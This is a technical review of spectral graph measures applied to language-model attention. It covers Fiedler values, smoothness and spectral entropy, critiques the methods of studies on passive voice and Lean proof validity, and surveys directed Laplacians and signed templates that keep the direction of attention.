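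*Smoothness* measures whether strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states. It starts from the *Dirichlet energy*,

$$E = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$. In the example this is $0.4 \cdot 10^2 + 0.3 \cdot 20^2 + 0.15 \cdot 10^2 = 175$. *Geometry of Reason* divides $E$ by its largest possible value, the top eigenvalue times the total energy, and subtracts the result from 1. The example scores 0.88, where 1 would mean that all hidden states are identical.

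The *high-frequency energy ratio* is the share of energy in the upper half of the eigenvectors. With three tokens, the usual cutoff includes the last two eigenvectors, so the ratio is 0.14.

*Spectral entropy* has two definitions. The voice and proof studies calculate it from the shares of energy $p_m$:

$$-\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

The entropy is 0.51 in the example. Its exponential, 1.66, is the number of equally used eigenvectors that would give the same entropy. Noël later replaces $p_m$ with each eigenvalue's share of the sum of eigenvalues and uses base-2 logarithms, which gives 0.95. If all three tokens had the same hidden state, the entropy over energy would fall to 0, while the entropy over eigenvalues would stay at 0.95. Results from the two versions therefore aren't comparable, even though both versions have the same name.

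The measures that use hidden states also depend on what the tokens have in common. Subtracting 10 from every hidden state in the example gives (0, 10, 20). This doesn't change the attention or the differences between tokens, but the high-frequency ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.40 and smoothness falls from 0.88 to 0.67. A change in either measure therefore doesn't necessarily mean the attention changed.

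A single hidden state with a large norm can distort them too. Suppose every token attends to the first, whose hidden state has norm 10, while the others have norm 1, and all the hidden states are orthogonal. The top eigenvector, which contrasts the first token with the rest, accounts for about 50% of the energy in a text of 100 tokens but only 20% in one of 400. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) removes the start token and rescales each attention row to sum to 1, which limits this problem. *Geometry of Reason* describes no such step.

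### Averaging the heads

Noël's studies weight each head by its total attention mass, the sum of all entries in its attention matrix. Every row sums to 1, so this total is $n$ for every head in a text of $n$ tokens, and the weighted average equals a plain average.

*Geometry of Reason* acknowledges that the masses are equal but reports 94.1% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B with mass weighting and 93.6% with a plain average. The two methods are mathematically identical when the masses are equal, so the calculations must have differed in some other way. For the same reason, the closeness of the two results isn't evidence of robustness.

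Averaging attention heads can hide how the tokens are connected in each one. Suppose that in one head, tokens 1 and 2 attend only to each other, and so do tokens 3 and 4. In another head, the pairs are 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. Each head's graph is in two pieces, so its Fiedler value is 0. The average of the two graphs connects all four tokens in a ring and has a Fiedler value of 1.

### What the Fiedler value measures

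If every token attends only to one sink, each other token has a single edge, which connects it to the sink with weight 0.5. The Fiedler value is then 0.5 for any text of three or more tokens. If every token attends equally to all tokens, the Fiedler value is 1. The second singular value of $M$ is 0 in both cases because all rows of $A$ are the same, so only the Fiedler value distinguishes them.

Under a causal mask, the Fiedler value no longer distinguishes uniform attention from a complete sink, because it is exactly 0.5 for both. The second singular value now distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the sink and, with three tokens, 0.60 for uniform causal attention.

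The mask also limits how high the Fiedler value can go. No other token attends to the last one, so its edges to the others have a total weight of at most 0.5. The Fiedler value is the smallest possible ratio of

$$\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2 \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_i x_i^2$$

among non-zero vectors whose entries add up to zero. Setting the last entry to $n - 1$ and all others to −1 gives

$$\lambda_2 \le \frac{0.5\,n^2}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n}{2(n-1)}$$

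The limit is 0.75 for three tokens, 0.56 for 10 and 0.51 for 50. It applies to averages over heads as well.

Some published Fiedler values exceed this bound. Noël reports values of 0.80 to 0.94, which $D - W$ can't produce for any causal text of three or more tokens. *Geometry of Reason* gives an average of 0.536 for valid proofs in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. That is too high for any text of more than 14 tokens, and only 91 of the 454 proofs had fewer than 50 tokens. A normalized Laplacian can reach higher values, so the software may have used one. The voice study defines $D - W$ in its main text, but an appendix gives a normalized version as the default.

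Text length can also strongly affect the Fiedler value. If every token after the first attends only to the one before it, the value is $1 - \cos(\pi/n)$ for $n$ tokens. This is 0.049 for 10 tokens and 0.012 for 20, so doubling the length divides it by about four. A comparison between texts of different lengths can therefore show a drop in connectivity even when the head has the same attention pattern in both.

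### Active and passive sentences

Changing "the dog chased the cat" to "the cat was chased by the dog" alters the grammar but keeps the meaning. Noël tested Phi-3-Mini, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B on this change, with at least ten paraphrases per voice in each language. The main result for each language was the Fiedler value for passive sentences minus that for active ones, averaged over layers 2 to 5.

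The largest change was in Phi-3-Mini, where the value for English fell by 0.446. The value for French fell by 0.134, and those for the other languages changed by no more than about 0.02. In a repeat with 50 English paraphrases per voice, the English value fell by 0.444. The other two models showed only small shifts.

This study has no classification threshold, but Noël did have to choose which layers to analyze, and fixed layers 2 to 5 before the main analysis, partly based on pilot tests. Moving this window by one layer gave the same direction of change.

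English passives usually need extra words, such as "was" and "by", so Noël limited the difference in length to two tokens where possible. Since the other two models showed little change in English, a general effect of length is unlikely to explain the Phi-3 result, though the result could still reflect how Phi-3 handles certain words or word pieces. Noël considers a training emphasis on English a plausible cause, but acknowledges that tokenization and other factors could produce a similar pattern.

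The study also reports a correlation of −0.976 in Phi-3-Mini between the change in the Fiedler value and the change in how well the model predicts the sentence. This correlation depends largely on one point, English, which lies far from a tight cluster of other languages. Noël later reports the same three correlations (−0.976 for Phi-3, −0.627 for Qwen and −0.143 for Llama) with the same confidence intervals, but for 10 languages instead of 20 and with a larger Llama model, so the later figures can't count as independent confirmation.

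A further experiment switched off groups of early attention heads. In Phi-3-Mini, this changed the average Fiedler value in layers 2 to 5 by at most 0.012, far less than the 0.446 drop. This result shows that these heads influence the graph slightly, but does not establish that they cause the drop.

The normalization check can't show whether normalization matters because it omits the unnormalized Laplacian $D - W$. It compares the symmetric normalized Laplacian with the random-walk Laplacian $I - D^{-1}W$, and these always have the same eigenvalues. The study nevertheless reports average changes of −0.105 and −0.112 for Phi-3-Mini, which suggests a numerical or procedural difference. These averages are also hard to reconcile with the results for individual languages, since one value of −0.446, one of −0.134 and 18 within 0.02 of zero can't average below −0.047.

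### Valid and invalid proofs

*Geometry of Reason* uses 454 proofs of competition problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People wrote the 154 valid proofs and language models wrote the 300 invalid ones. The study ran every proof through seven models and looked for the diagnostic and layer that best separated the two groups.

It reports effect sizes as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a $d$ of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98, and a $d$ of 1.3 to 0.82. These are the results for the five models with more than two billion parameters:

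| Model | Best diagnostic | $d$ | Accuracy, tuned on all proofs | Accuracy, held-out proofs | Accuracy, nested cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | High-frequency ratio | 2.97 | 94.9% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High-frequency ratio | 3.00 | 94.1% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | High-frequency ratio | 2.43 | 89.9% | 80.2% | 85.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness | 3.30 | 93.4% | 75.8% | 84.8% |
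| Mistral-7B | Smoothness | 2.09 | 85.9% | 73.6% | 83.9% |

The tuned figures come from choosing the threshold on the same proofs used to measure accuracy, while the held-out figures use separate proofs. Nested cross-validation also keeps the test proofs out of the choice of diagnostic and layer, so its figures are the fairest estimate of accuracy on new proofs. The paper attributes the gap between tuned and held-out figures to calibration rather than overfitting, because the classifier has only one threshold. But the tuned results also depend on a choice among five quantities in up to 32 layers, and that choice can overfit too.

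The method needs no training but does need labelled examples. When a threshold from Llama-3.1-8B was applied to three other models, accuracy fell to about 50%. The study estimates that a new model needs about 50 labelled proofs.

A larger problem is that the spectral method helped to choose the labels used in the main results. Noël inspected proofs that the method classified as valid but Lean had rejected, and found that many were mathematically sound. Noël calls this "Platonic validity" and relabels between 33 and 51 proofs as valid, depending on the model. A proof's validity can't depend on which model processes it, so the seven models should share one set of labels.

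Two raters examined 51 of these proofs and agreed well with each other. They classified 37.3% as semantically valid with minor problems and 27.5% as having missing imports or other technical failures. But 13.7%, or about seven proofs, were incomplete, with the model admitting failure. For Llama-3.1-8B, the relabelling affects 39 proofs, or 8.6% of the total. At the same threshold, accuracy against the original labels would be about 85.5% instead of 94.1%, while always answering "invalid" would score 66%.

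Authorship is another possible explanation, since people wrote all the originally valid proofs and models wrote the rest. One of Noël's two controls compared 16 model-written proofs that had been reclassified as valid with 16 that contained real errors. Only the Fiedler value in the last layer differed significantly ($d = 1.30$). If the reclassified proofs came from cases where the spectral method and Lean gave different results, some separation is built into the comparison.

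The other control, which is more convincing, used 40 human-written proofs damaged by deleting steps or inserting the wrong lemmas. The damage raised the high-frequency ratio in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.331 to 0.378 ($d = 1.10$). The main comparison for the same layer has averages of 0.332 and 0.450, so the damage reproduces about 40% of that difference. Style, authorship or length could account for much of the rest. Deleting steps also shortens a proof, so even this control doesn't isolate logic completely.

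Accuracy was between 91% and 98% in each of five length bands, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result. However, the effect was much smaller for longer proofs, falling from $d = 6.69$ for proofs with a single Lean command to $d = 1.31$ for the 206 proofs with seven or more.

The smoothness results need particular caution. The paper's formula limits smoothness to between 0 and 1, but the reported averages range from −0.144 to 1.012. The paper describes negative values as degenerate cases, but the formula doesn't allow them. The paper also says that valid proofs are consistently smoother than invalid ones, although their smoothness is lower in several middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

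Mistral gave its best result with smoothness, which the paper attributes to the model's sliding attention window of 4,096 tokens. But four-fifths of the proofs had at most about 400 tokens, so the window couldn't have restricted attention while the model processed them. Phi-3.5-mini, which the paper lists as having no such window, also gave its best result with smoothness.

Changing the Laplacian made little difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, $d$ was 3.00 with $D - W$ and 2.88 with the symmetric normalized version. This check compares different spectra, unlike the one in the voice study. The similar results suggest that heavily attended tokens don't explain the whole effect, but they don't show how much of it comes from the hidden states rather than from attention.

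The most useful evidence for practice comes from proof search. Llama-3.1-8B generated 16 attempts at each problem, and each selection method picked one. Picking by the high-frequency ratio succeeded on 34.2% of problems, compared with 29.8% for picking the attempt with the highest model probability and 22.4% for picking at random. The same model generated all the attempts, so differences between human and machine writing can't explain the gain. The study reports no confidence intervals for these figures.

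Results were weaker for ordinary mathematical prose. Across 227 solutions processed by Llama-3.2-1B, $d$ was 0.78. The classifier reached 77.1% accuracy, barely above the 76.6% from always choosing the more common answer. On a balanced subset, where guessing would score 50%, it reached 68.4%.

### Traces of training history

Noël tested the passive voice again with 12 models and 10 languages. In Phi-3-mini, the Fiedler value for English in layer 2 was 0.90 for active sentences and 0.14 for passive ones ($d = 8.42$). The drop averaged 0.62 over layers 2 to 5, and Phi-3.5-mini showed a similar drop of 0.64. The earlier voice study's English result was replicated, but its French effect shrank from −0.134 to −0.02.

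Earlier and later Phi models showed no such drop. Noël suggests that it arose when Microsoft moved from training focused on code to training for chat, and disappeared in Phi-4. This hypothesis about training is based on finished models, and Noël acknowledges that testing it would require training the same architecture on different mixtures of data. The evidence on Phi-2 is also inconsistent, with its English Fiedler value given as 0.20 to 0.30 in one table and 0.94 in another.

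Differences other than voice could explain the results. The paper's example pair is "The author translated the account" and "The account had been evaluated by the electrician", which also differ in verb, tense, agent and length. The sample size is unclear too, because the paper gives both 20 and 200 pairs per language.

The Fiedler value fell by about 0.13 when Noël lengthened sentences with adjectives, and by about 0.24 when he made them harder with a relative clause. This suggests that the effect persists across some changes in length. But the value fell by only 0.18 for ordinary sentences in the same test, far less than the 0.76 in the main result, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the choice of sentences.

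In another experiment, Phi-4 read 30 Japanese sentences in standard script, the same sentences in Latin letters, and English translations. The average Fiedler value was 0.78 for the standard script and 0.25 for both the romanized sentences and the translations. Noël concludes that connectivity follows tokenization density rather than language. But changing the script usually changes the number of tokens, so length could also explain the difference. In pilot tests, leaving out just the final punctuation in the romanized sentences raised their connectivity.

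Noël also tried to identify model families from smoothness in layer 2. Values below 0.50 indicated Phi-3, values from 0.50 to just under 1.00 indicated Qwen, and higher values indicated Llama or Mistral. These rules correctly classified all nine models in the main set and four held-out checkpoints. If the metric and layer had been fixed in advance and the models were independent, a random ordering would separate groups of two, four and three models once in 210 times. But Noël had several metrics and many layers to choose from, and models from one family share design choices and tokenizers. Noël reports fixing the cutoffs before the held-out test but does not say how he chose them.

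The definition of smoothness adds to the uncertainty. This study describes it as Dirichlet energy divided by signal size, so a higher value means a rougher signal. Yet it labels the models with the lowest values "rough" and those with the highest "smooth".

To test whether the loss of connectivity matters, Noël added a vector to the layer 2 hidden states of passive sentences to shift them towards those of active sentences. In Phi-3-mini, this restored 36% of the lost connectivity and reduced perplexity (prediction error) by 9.5%. In Llama-3.2-3B, it restored only 1.3% of the lost connectivity but reduced perplexity by 26.8%. Prediction can therefore improve with almost no recovery in connectivity, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recovery helped Phi-3-mini.

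The normalization check again compares the random-walk and symmetric versions, which have the same eigenvalues.

### Use by another research group

No outside researchers appear to have published a replication of the proof or voice results. The closest work is by Bao and colleagues, who thank Noël for discussions but belong to a separate group. They applied three of the diagnostics to a new question, whether the patterns in a sequence of numbers affect how a language model represents it.

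Their ten types of sequence ranged from constant numbers through repeating cycles to chaos. They ran Llama-3.2-3B on 20 examples of each type at 20 lengths, from 100 to 2,000 tokens. The design avoids several problems in the earlier studies. Each number and comma takes one token, so the researchers could compare sequences of equal length. They took a plain average over heads, used the Fiedler value of the normalized Laplacian, and averaged each diagnostic over all layers instead of searching for the best layer.

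With enough context, chaotic sequences had lower Fiedler values, more high-frequency energy and higher spectral entropy than constant or repeating ones. Sequences that repeat every 32 or 64 numbers at first followed the chaotic ones, then turned upward at about 300 and 400 tokens. This fits the idea that the model needs to see several repetitions before it treats a long cycle differently from chaos. Shuffling the numbers weakened the differences considerably, so the set of tokens alone doesn't explain them.

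The broad trends also appeared in Phi-4, SmolLM3 and other Llama models. Controls that used only attention or only hidden states showed them as well, though the combined diagnostics separated the sequence types more clearly. The study supports using the method to describe how a model represents its input, but it doesn't test whether the model's reasoning is correct.

Bao and colleagues found that the high-frequency ratio and spectral entropy rise together as sequences become more complex, whereas the proof study, *Geometry of Reason*, found a correlation of −0.975 between them in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The start token could explain the negative correlation. If it is a sink and has a hidden state with a very large norm, most of the energy can be in a single high-frequency eigenvector, which gives a high ratio and a low entropy. Repeating the proof study without the start token would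 show how much of its signal comes from that position.

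## Limits of symmetric spectra and tools that keep direction

The Fiedler value, conductance and the second singular value $\sigma_2$ all come from symmetric matrices, but attention is directed. Dahlem and colleagues prove that such quantities can't show which way information flows. Other matrices keep the direction of edges, but most keep it in their eigenvectors, so their eigenvalues have the same limitation.

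### The orientation-blindness theorem

Transposing the normalized operator $M$ swaps the roles of queries and keys. If token 3 attends to token 1 in $M$, token 1 attends to token 3 in $M^\top$. The theorem states that a diagnostic $F$ satisfies

$$F(M) = F(M^\top)$$

if it depends only on the singular values of $M$, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part $M_s$. Dahlem and colleagues call such a diagnostic orientation-blind.

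The proof for singular values uses the bipartite graph's dilation $H$, whose eigenvalues are plus and minus the singular values of $M$. Listing the keys before the queries swaps $M$ and $M^\top$ in the off-diagonal blocks of $H$, which gives the dilation of $M^\top$. Reordering the nodes leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so $M$ and $M^\top$ have the same singular values. The symmetric part needs almost no proof, since $\frac{1}{2}(M + M^\top)$ stays the same when $M$ is replaced by $M^\top$.

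Their example has two tokens:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In $M$ the second token attends to the first, and in $M^\top$ the first attends to the second. Both matrices have the singular values 1 and 0 and the same symmetric part. (The empty rows mean that neither could come from a softmax, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

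The eigenvalues of $M$ itself also can't distinguish it from $M^\top$, because $M - \lambda I$ and $M^\top - \lambda I$ have the same determinant. But transposing $M$ exchanges its left and right singular vectors, so a diagnostic that treats query and key vectors separately can tell the two matrices apart.

### How far a diagnostic can differ

A converse result limits the diagnostics that do respond to transposition. A diagnostic is *$L$-Lipschitz* if changing the matrix by some amount, measured in Frobenius norm, changes the diagnostic by at most $L$ times that amount. For any such diagnostic,

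$$|F(M) - F(M^\top)| \le 2L\,\|M_a\|$$

where $M_a$ is the antisymmetric part. This follows directly from the definition, because $M - M^\top = 2M_a$. In the three-token example $\|M_a\|$ is about 0.55, so a diagnostic with $L = 1$ can differ by at most 1.09 between $M$ and its transpose.

The bound is useful only for comparing diagnostics on a common scale, since multiplying a score by 10 also multiplies $L$ by 10. A large antisymmetric part $M_a$ makes it possible to detect orientation but does not guarantee it, since the difference in $\sigma_2$ is zero however large $M_a$ is.

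### Orientation and the amount of asymmetry

The asymmetry coefficient $G$ measures how one-sided attention is, but not its direction. Transposing $M$ reverses the sign of $M_a$ but not its size, so $G(M) = G(M^\top)$. Singular values also respond to asymmetry, which is why $\sigma_2$ could distinguish a three-token ring from a head with the same symmetric part.

Dahlem and colleagues make this distinction in a remark but don't keep to it. In an appendix, they state that $G$ can detect orientation. They also report that adding $G$ to conductance and $\sigma_2$ raised a hallucination classifier's length-controlled AUROC from 0.721 to 0.745 on Llama-3.1-8B, and they attribute the gain to orientation information. But $G$ has the same value in both directions, so it can't supply that information. Llama is a causal model, so the gain more plausibly reflects how much its tokens attend to themselves.

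A further result shows how little a transpose-invariant diagnostic has to lose. Take the measure

$$\|X - M\|^2\,\|X - M^\top\|^2$$

For any matrix $M$, there is a measure that gives the same value for $X$ and $X^\top$ and is zero only when $X$ is $M$ or $M^\top$. All transpose-invariant measures together therefore determine a matrix up to transposition. Any particular set of eigenvalues loses much more, including which token has which role.

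### What the loss costs

For a causal head, anyone who knows the order of the tokens can rule out the transpose, where tokens would attend to later tokens, which the mask prevents. The theorem still holds for causal heads, but the loss it describes doesn't matter in practice.

Cross-attention is similar, since its queries come from the decoder and its keys from the encoder. In the main experiments of Dahlem and colleagues, only BERT has heads in which either of two tokens can attend to the other. GPT-2, Pythia and the Flan-T5 decoder use causal masks, as do all the newer models they tested.

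The loss is real for bidirectional attention. Consider an invented head in which each token attends mostly to the next one in a ring:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.7 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its transpose is also a valid attention matrix, in which the ring runs the other way. Every token receives a total attention of 1, so normalization changes nothing. Both heads have singular values of 1, 0.56 and 0.56, eigenvalues of 1 and $-0.2 \pm 0.52i$, and a $G$ of 0.58. The complex eigenvalues show that attention circulates, but not in which direction.

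Such exact pairs are rare, because without a mask $M^\top$ belongs to another attention head only if all tokens receive equal attention. $M$ sends $\sqrt{c}$ to the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$, and $M^\top$ sends $\mathbf{1}$ back to $\sqrt{c}$, so $\sqrt{c}$ is an eigenvector of $M^\top M$ with eigenvalue 1. If $M^\top$ also came from an attention head, $\mathbf{1}$ would be an eigenvector of $M^\top M$ with eigenvalue 1 too. Softmax makes every entry of $M^\top M$ positive, and a positive matrix has only one positive eigenvector, up to scaling. The two vectors must then be proportional, so the column sums $c$ are equal.

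Methods that use the symmetrized attention $W$ lose direction in many more cases. These two heads have the same $W$ and the same received attention (1.2, 1.0 and 0.8):

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Attention circulates from token 1 to 2 to 3 in the left head and in the opposite direction in the right head. Every quantity computed from $W$ alone, including the Fiedler value, is identical for the two heads. The second singular value of $M$ differs, at 0.45 for the left head and 0.38 for the right, but neither value indicates the direction of circulation.

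### Directed Laplacians and non-reversible chains

In 2005, the mathematician Fan Chung extended the Laplacian and the Cheeger inequality to directed graphs. Dahlem and colleagues call this the natural setting for causal attention. Her Laplacian treats the graph as a Markov chain with transition matrix $P$ and stationary distribution $\pi$. For tokens $i$ and $j$, it averages the traffic in the two directions, $\pi_i P_{ij}$ and $\pi_j P_{ji}$, and divides by $\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}$. With $\Phi$ as the diagonal matrix of the entries of $\pi$, the result is

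$$L_\pi = I - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{1/2} P\, \Phi^{-1/2} + \Phi^{-1/2} P^\top \Phi^{1/2}\right)$$

Edge directions affect $\pi$, but the average discards the direction of the traffic. Reversing the chain in time swaps $\pi_i P_{ij}$ with $\pi_j P_{ji}$ and leaves $L_\pi$ unchanged. For the ring head $R$, the eigenvalues of $L_\pi$ are 0, 1.2 and 1.2 in both directions.

Another way to reverse a head is to transpose its weights and rescale the rows to sum to 1. This generally changes $\pi$, so the Laplacian's eigenvalues can change too. For the earlier unmasked head $B$, the second-smallest eigenvalue falls from 0.97 to 0.90, but someone who saw only one of these values couldn't tell whether it came from the original head or the reversed one.

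With causal attention, the stationary distribution in the three-token example is (1, 0, 0), so $\Phi^{-1/2}$ would divide by zero. Adding random jumps, as Erel and colleagues did for vision models, makes every entry of $\pi$ positive. If the walker follows the attention weights 85% of the time, the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L_\pi$ is 0.76. At 99% it is 0.72, and it approaches 0.718 as the jumps become rarer.

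The second-smallest eigenvalue is therefore fairly stable here, but it no longer describes the whole head. As the jumps become rarer, the walker spends nearly all its time on the first token, and the entries of $L_\pi$ that link that token to the others shrink towards zero. In the limit, the eigenvalue depends only on tokens 2 and 3, even though the first token receives most of the attention.

In 1991, James Fill analyzed *non-reversible* Markov chains, in which traffic between two states can be unequal. He multiplied the chain by its time reversal, whereas Chung's Laplacian averages the two. The eigenvalues of this product set a minimum rate at which the chain approaches its stationary distribution. For the ring head, they are 1, 0.31 and 0.31, and each step multiplies the differences between tokens by exactly $\sqrt{0.31} \approx 0.56$. The averaged matrix has an eigenvalue of −0.2 instead,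 which would suggest much faster mixing.

Fill's product is the better guide to mixing in this example because averaging the two directions cancels the circulation. However, the product also needs a stationary distribution with no zeros, and it gives the same eigenvalues for both directions of the ring.

### Hermitian matrices

Complex numbers offer another way to record direction. A *Hermitian* matrix is one in which entries on opposite sides of the diagonal are complex conjugates, meaning that their imaginary parts have opposite signs. Its eigenvalues are always real. Cucuringu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Hermitian matrices for clustering directed graphs*, give each pair of nodes $u$ and $v$ the entry

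$$H_{uv} = i\,(w_{uv} - w_{vu})$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$ and $i$ is the imaginary unit. Up to the factor $i$, this is twice the antisymmetric part of the weight matrix.

The algorithm is meant to find groups of nodes that differ in the direction of their connections rather than the number. Squaring $H$ shows how this works. In a graph with unweighted edges, the entry of $H^2$ for a pair of nodes increases with each node that sends edges to both or receives edges from both, and decreases with each node that receives an edge from one and sends an edge to the other. The algorithm groups the nodes using the eigenvectors of $H$ whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero.

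The main example is migration between 3,107 US counties from 1995 to 2000. Adding the flows in both directions produced groups that largely followed state borders, since people mostly move nearby. The Hermitian matrix instead grouped distant counties with similar economic profiles and revealed movement from rural to more urban areas. Between the pair of groups with the most lopsided flow, 68% of the migration went one way. On artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes with known groups, the method also recovered those groups better than several alternatives, including ones based on singular vectors.

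This is good evidence that symmetrizing can erase a real pattern, but the groups the method finds don't reveal the direction of the edges between them. Reversing every edge turns $H$ into $-H$, which has the same eigenvectors. It also has the same set of eigenvalues, because the eigenvalues of $H$ come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. The algorithm ranks eigenvalues by absolute size, so it finds the same groups. Cucuringu and colleagues also score the imbalance between groups with an absolute value. The direction in their migration maps comes from comparing the original flows between the groups.

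A single eigenvector does preserve direction if one tracks the sign of its eigenvalue. For the ring head, the entries of the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue turn by 120 degrees in the complex plane from one token to the next, and reversing the ring reverses the turn. *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) describes a related result by Laenen and Sun, who proved that one complex eigenvector can recover groups arranged along a directed path.

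The disadvantage of $H$ for attention is that it cancels mutual weight. Two tokens that attend to each other with weight 0.4 have an entry of 0 in $H$, the same as two tokens that don't attend to each other. A causal head has no mutual attention between different tokens, so $H$ loses only the diagonal. In the three-token example, the eigenvalues of $H$ are 0 and ±1.04.

### The magnetic Laplacian

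The *magnetic Laplacian* keeps both the strength and the direction of a connection. It comes from the physics of particles in a magnetic field, as *Spectral Clustering for Directed Graphs via Likelihood Estimation on Stochastic Block Models* (2024) explains. In the version that Noël uses in the voice study, the entry for two different tokens is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{ij}\,e^{i\theta} + A_{ji}\,e^{-i\theta}\right)$$

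The factor $e^{i\theta}$ rotates a weight by an angle $\theta$ in the complex plane, and the weight for the opposite direction is rotated by $-\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the entry is the same as in the ordinary Laplacian.

Reversing all attention swaps $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$, which turns every entry into its complex conjugate. If the original matrix has a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ with eigenvector $v$, conjugating both sides of the eigenvalue equation shows that the reversed matrix has the same eigenvalue, with eigenvector $\bar{v}$. As with $H$, the reversal therefore conjugates the eigenvectors but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

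The eigenvalues do respond to how directed edges fit together around loops. If every token attends only to the first, or only to the one before it, the graph has no loops apart from self-attention. Rotating each token's entry by a suitable angle then cancels all the factors $e^{i\theta}$, and $\theta$ has no effect on the eigenvalues. The three-token example has one loop, which joins all three tokens, so its eigenvalues change with $\theta$:

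| Angle $\theta$ (radians) | Smallest eigenvalue | Second-smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.632 | 1.068 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.629 | 1.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.616 | 1.077 |
| $\pi/2$ | 0.063 | 0.505 | 1.132 |

These figures use $D - W$ for the diagonal, so the row for 0 is the ordinary Laplacian. A small angle barely changes the result.

### The directed checks in the voice study

Noël ran two checks to see whether symmetrizing the attention had caused the voice results, though neither tests direction well. Both reproduced the sign of the change in the Fiedler value and the layer where it first peaked, with magnitudes within 15% of the symmetrized ones.

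One check starts from the directed matrix $I - D_{\text{out}}^{-1}A$, where $D_{\text{out}}$ contains the row sums of $A$. These are all 1, so the matrix is just $I - A$. A footnote adds that Noël evaluated it through the average of the matrix and its transpose, which is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(I - A) + (I - A)^\top\right] = I - W$$

So the check also symmetrizes the attention, and it differs from the main analysis only in using $I$ in place of the degree matrix $D$. It is therefore best understood as a test of normalization. This substitution can change the eigenvalues considerably. In the three-token example, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.95 for $I - W$ and 0.63 for $D - W$. The smallest eigenvalue of $I - W$ is −0.26, whereas an ordinary Laplacian cannot have negative eigenvalues.

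The other check uses the magnetic Laplacian with $\theta = 0.2$, and Noël reports similar results for angles from 0.1 to 0.5. The magnetic Laplacian includes direction, but angles this small give it little influence. In the three-token example, the second-smallest eigenvalue changes by less than 0.5% at 0.2 and by about 2.5% at 0.5. The results should therefore agree closely with the symmetrized ones even if direction matters. Angles near $\pi/2$ would make a stronger test.

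The formula in the study also leaves each token's attention to itself on the diagonal, where the ordinary Laplacian cancels it. In the example, the eigenvalues would add up to 3 instead of 1.7, and setting $\theta$ to 0 wouldn't recover $D - W$. If the software followed this formula, the comparison changed the treatment of both self-attention and direction.

None of this by itself undermines the voice results, because the causal mask in all three models fixes the direction of every link.

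### Comparing attention with a signed template

The simplest way to recover orientation is to compare the attention matrix with a pattern whose direction is known. Dahlem and colleagues use a template matrix $T$ and the score

$$F_T(X) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} X_{ij}\,T_{ij}}{\|T\|}$$

This score is 1-Lipschitz. When $T = M - M^\top$, the scores of $M$ and $M^\top$ differ by exactly $2\|M_a\|$, which is the largest difference any 1-Lipschitz diagnostic can give.

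That template proves the bound is attainable, but it isn't usable in practice. If someone received $M^\top$ by mistake and built the template from it, the score would be the same positive number as for $M$. A useful template has to come from a source other than the head under test.

One option is a template with 1 below the diagonal, −1 above it and 0 on it, which gives a positive score when tokens mostly attend to earlier tokens. In the three-token example, $M$ scores 0.54 and its transpose scores −0.54, a difference of 1.08, which is close to the maximum of 1.09. For a causal head, though, the sign is uninformative because the mask blocks attention to later tokens, so the score is never negative.

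For bidirectional heads, the sign is informative if the template suits the pattern. The same template gives −0.24 for the ring head $R$ and 0.24 for its reverse, because two of the ring's three main links point one way and one points the other. A template that follows the ring gives 0.73 and −0.73. An unsuitable template can give 0 for both directions, so researchers need to know roughly beforehand which direction matters, for example from an answer back to the question.

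Other direct measures also keep direction without any spectrum. Lookback Lens, a hallucination detector from 2024, compares how much attention newly generated tokens give to the original context and to each other. Transposing the attention matrix can change its result, although Dahlem and colleagues class it as transpose-invariant. If the first token of the three-token example is the context, the third token gives it 60% of its attention in the original matrix and none in the transpose.

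Dahlem and colleagues report that a signed score recovered orientation in a synthetic test. In an exploratory comparison of model types, the signed score added information where the direction of attention depended strongly on content, but it did not work as a detector everywhere. In their view, a spectral theory that keeps the antisymmetric part alongside conductance is still an open problem.

They also point out that a positive score might accompany errors on one benchmark and correct answers on another, so users would need labelled examples, perhaps 50 to 100, to interpret the direction. Their evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from conductance, whose relation to hallucination reversed between HaluEval and MedHallu, and not from a signed score.
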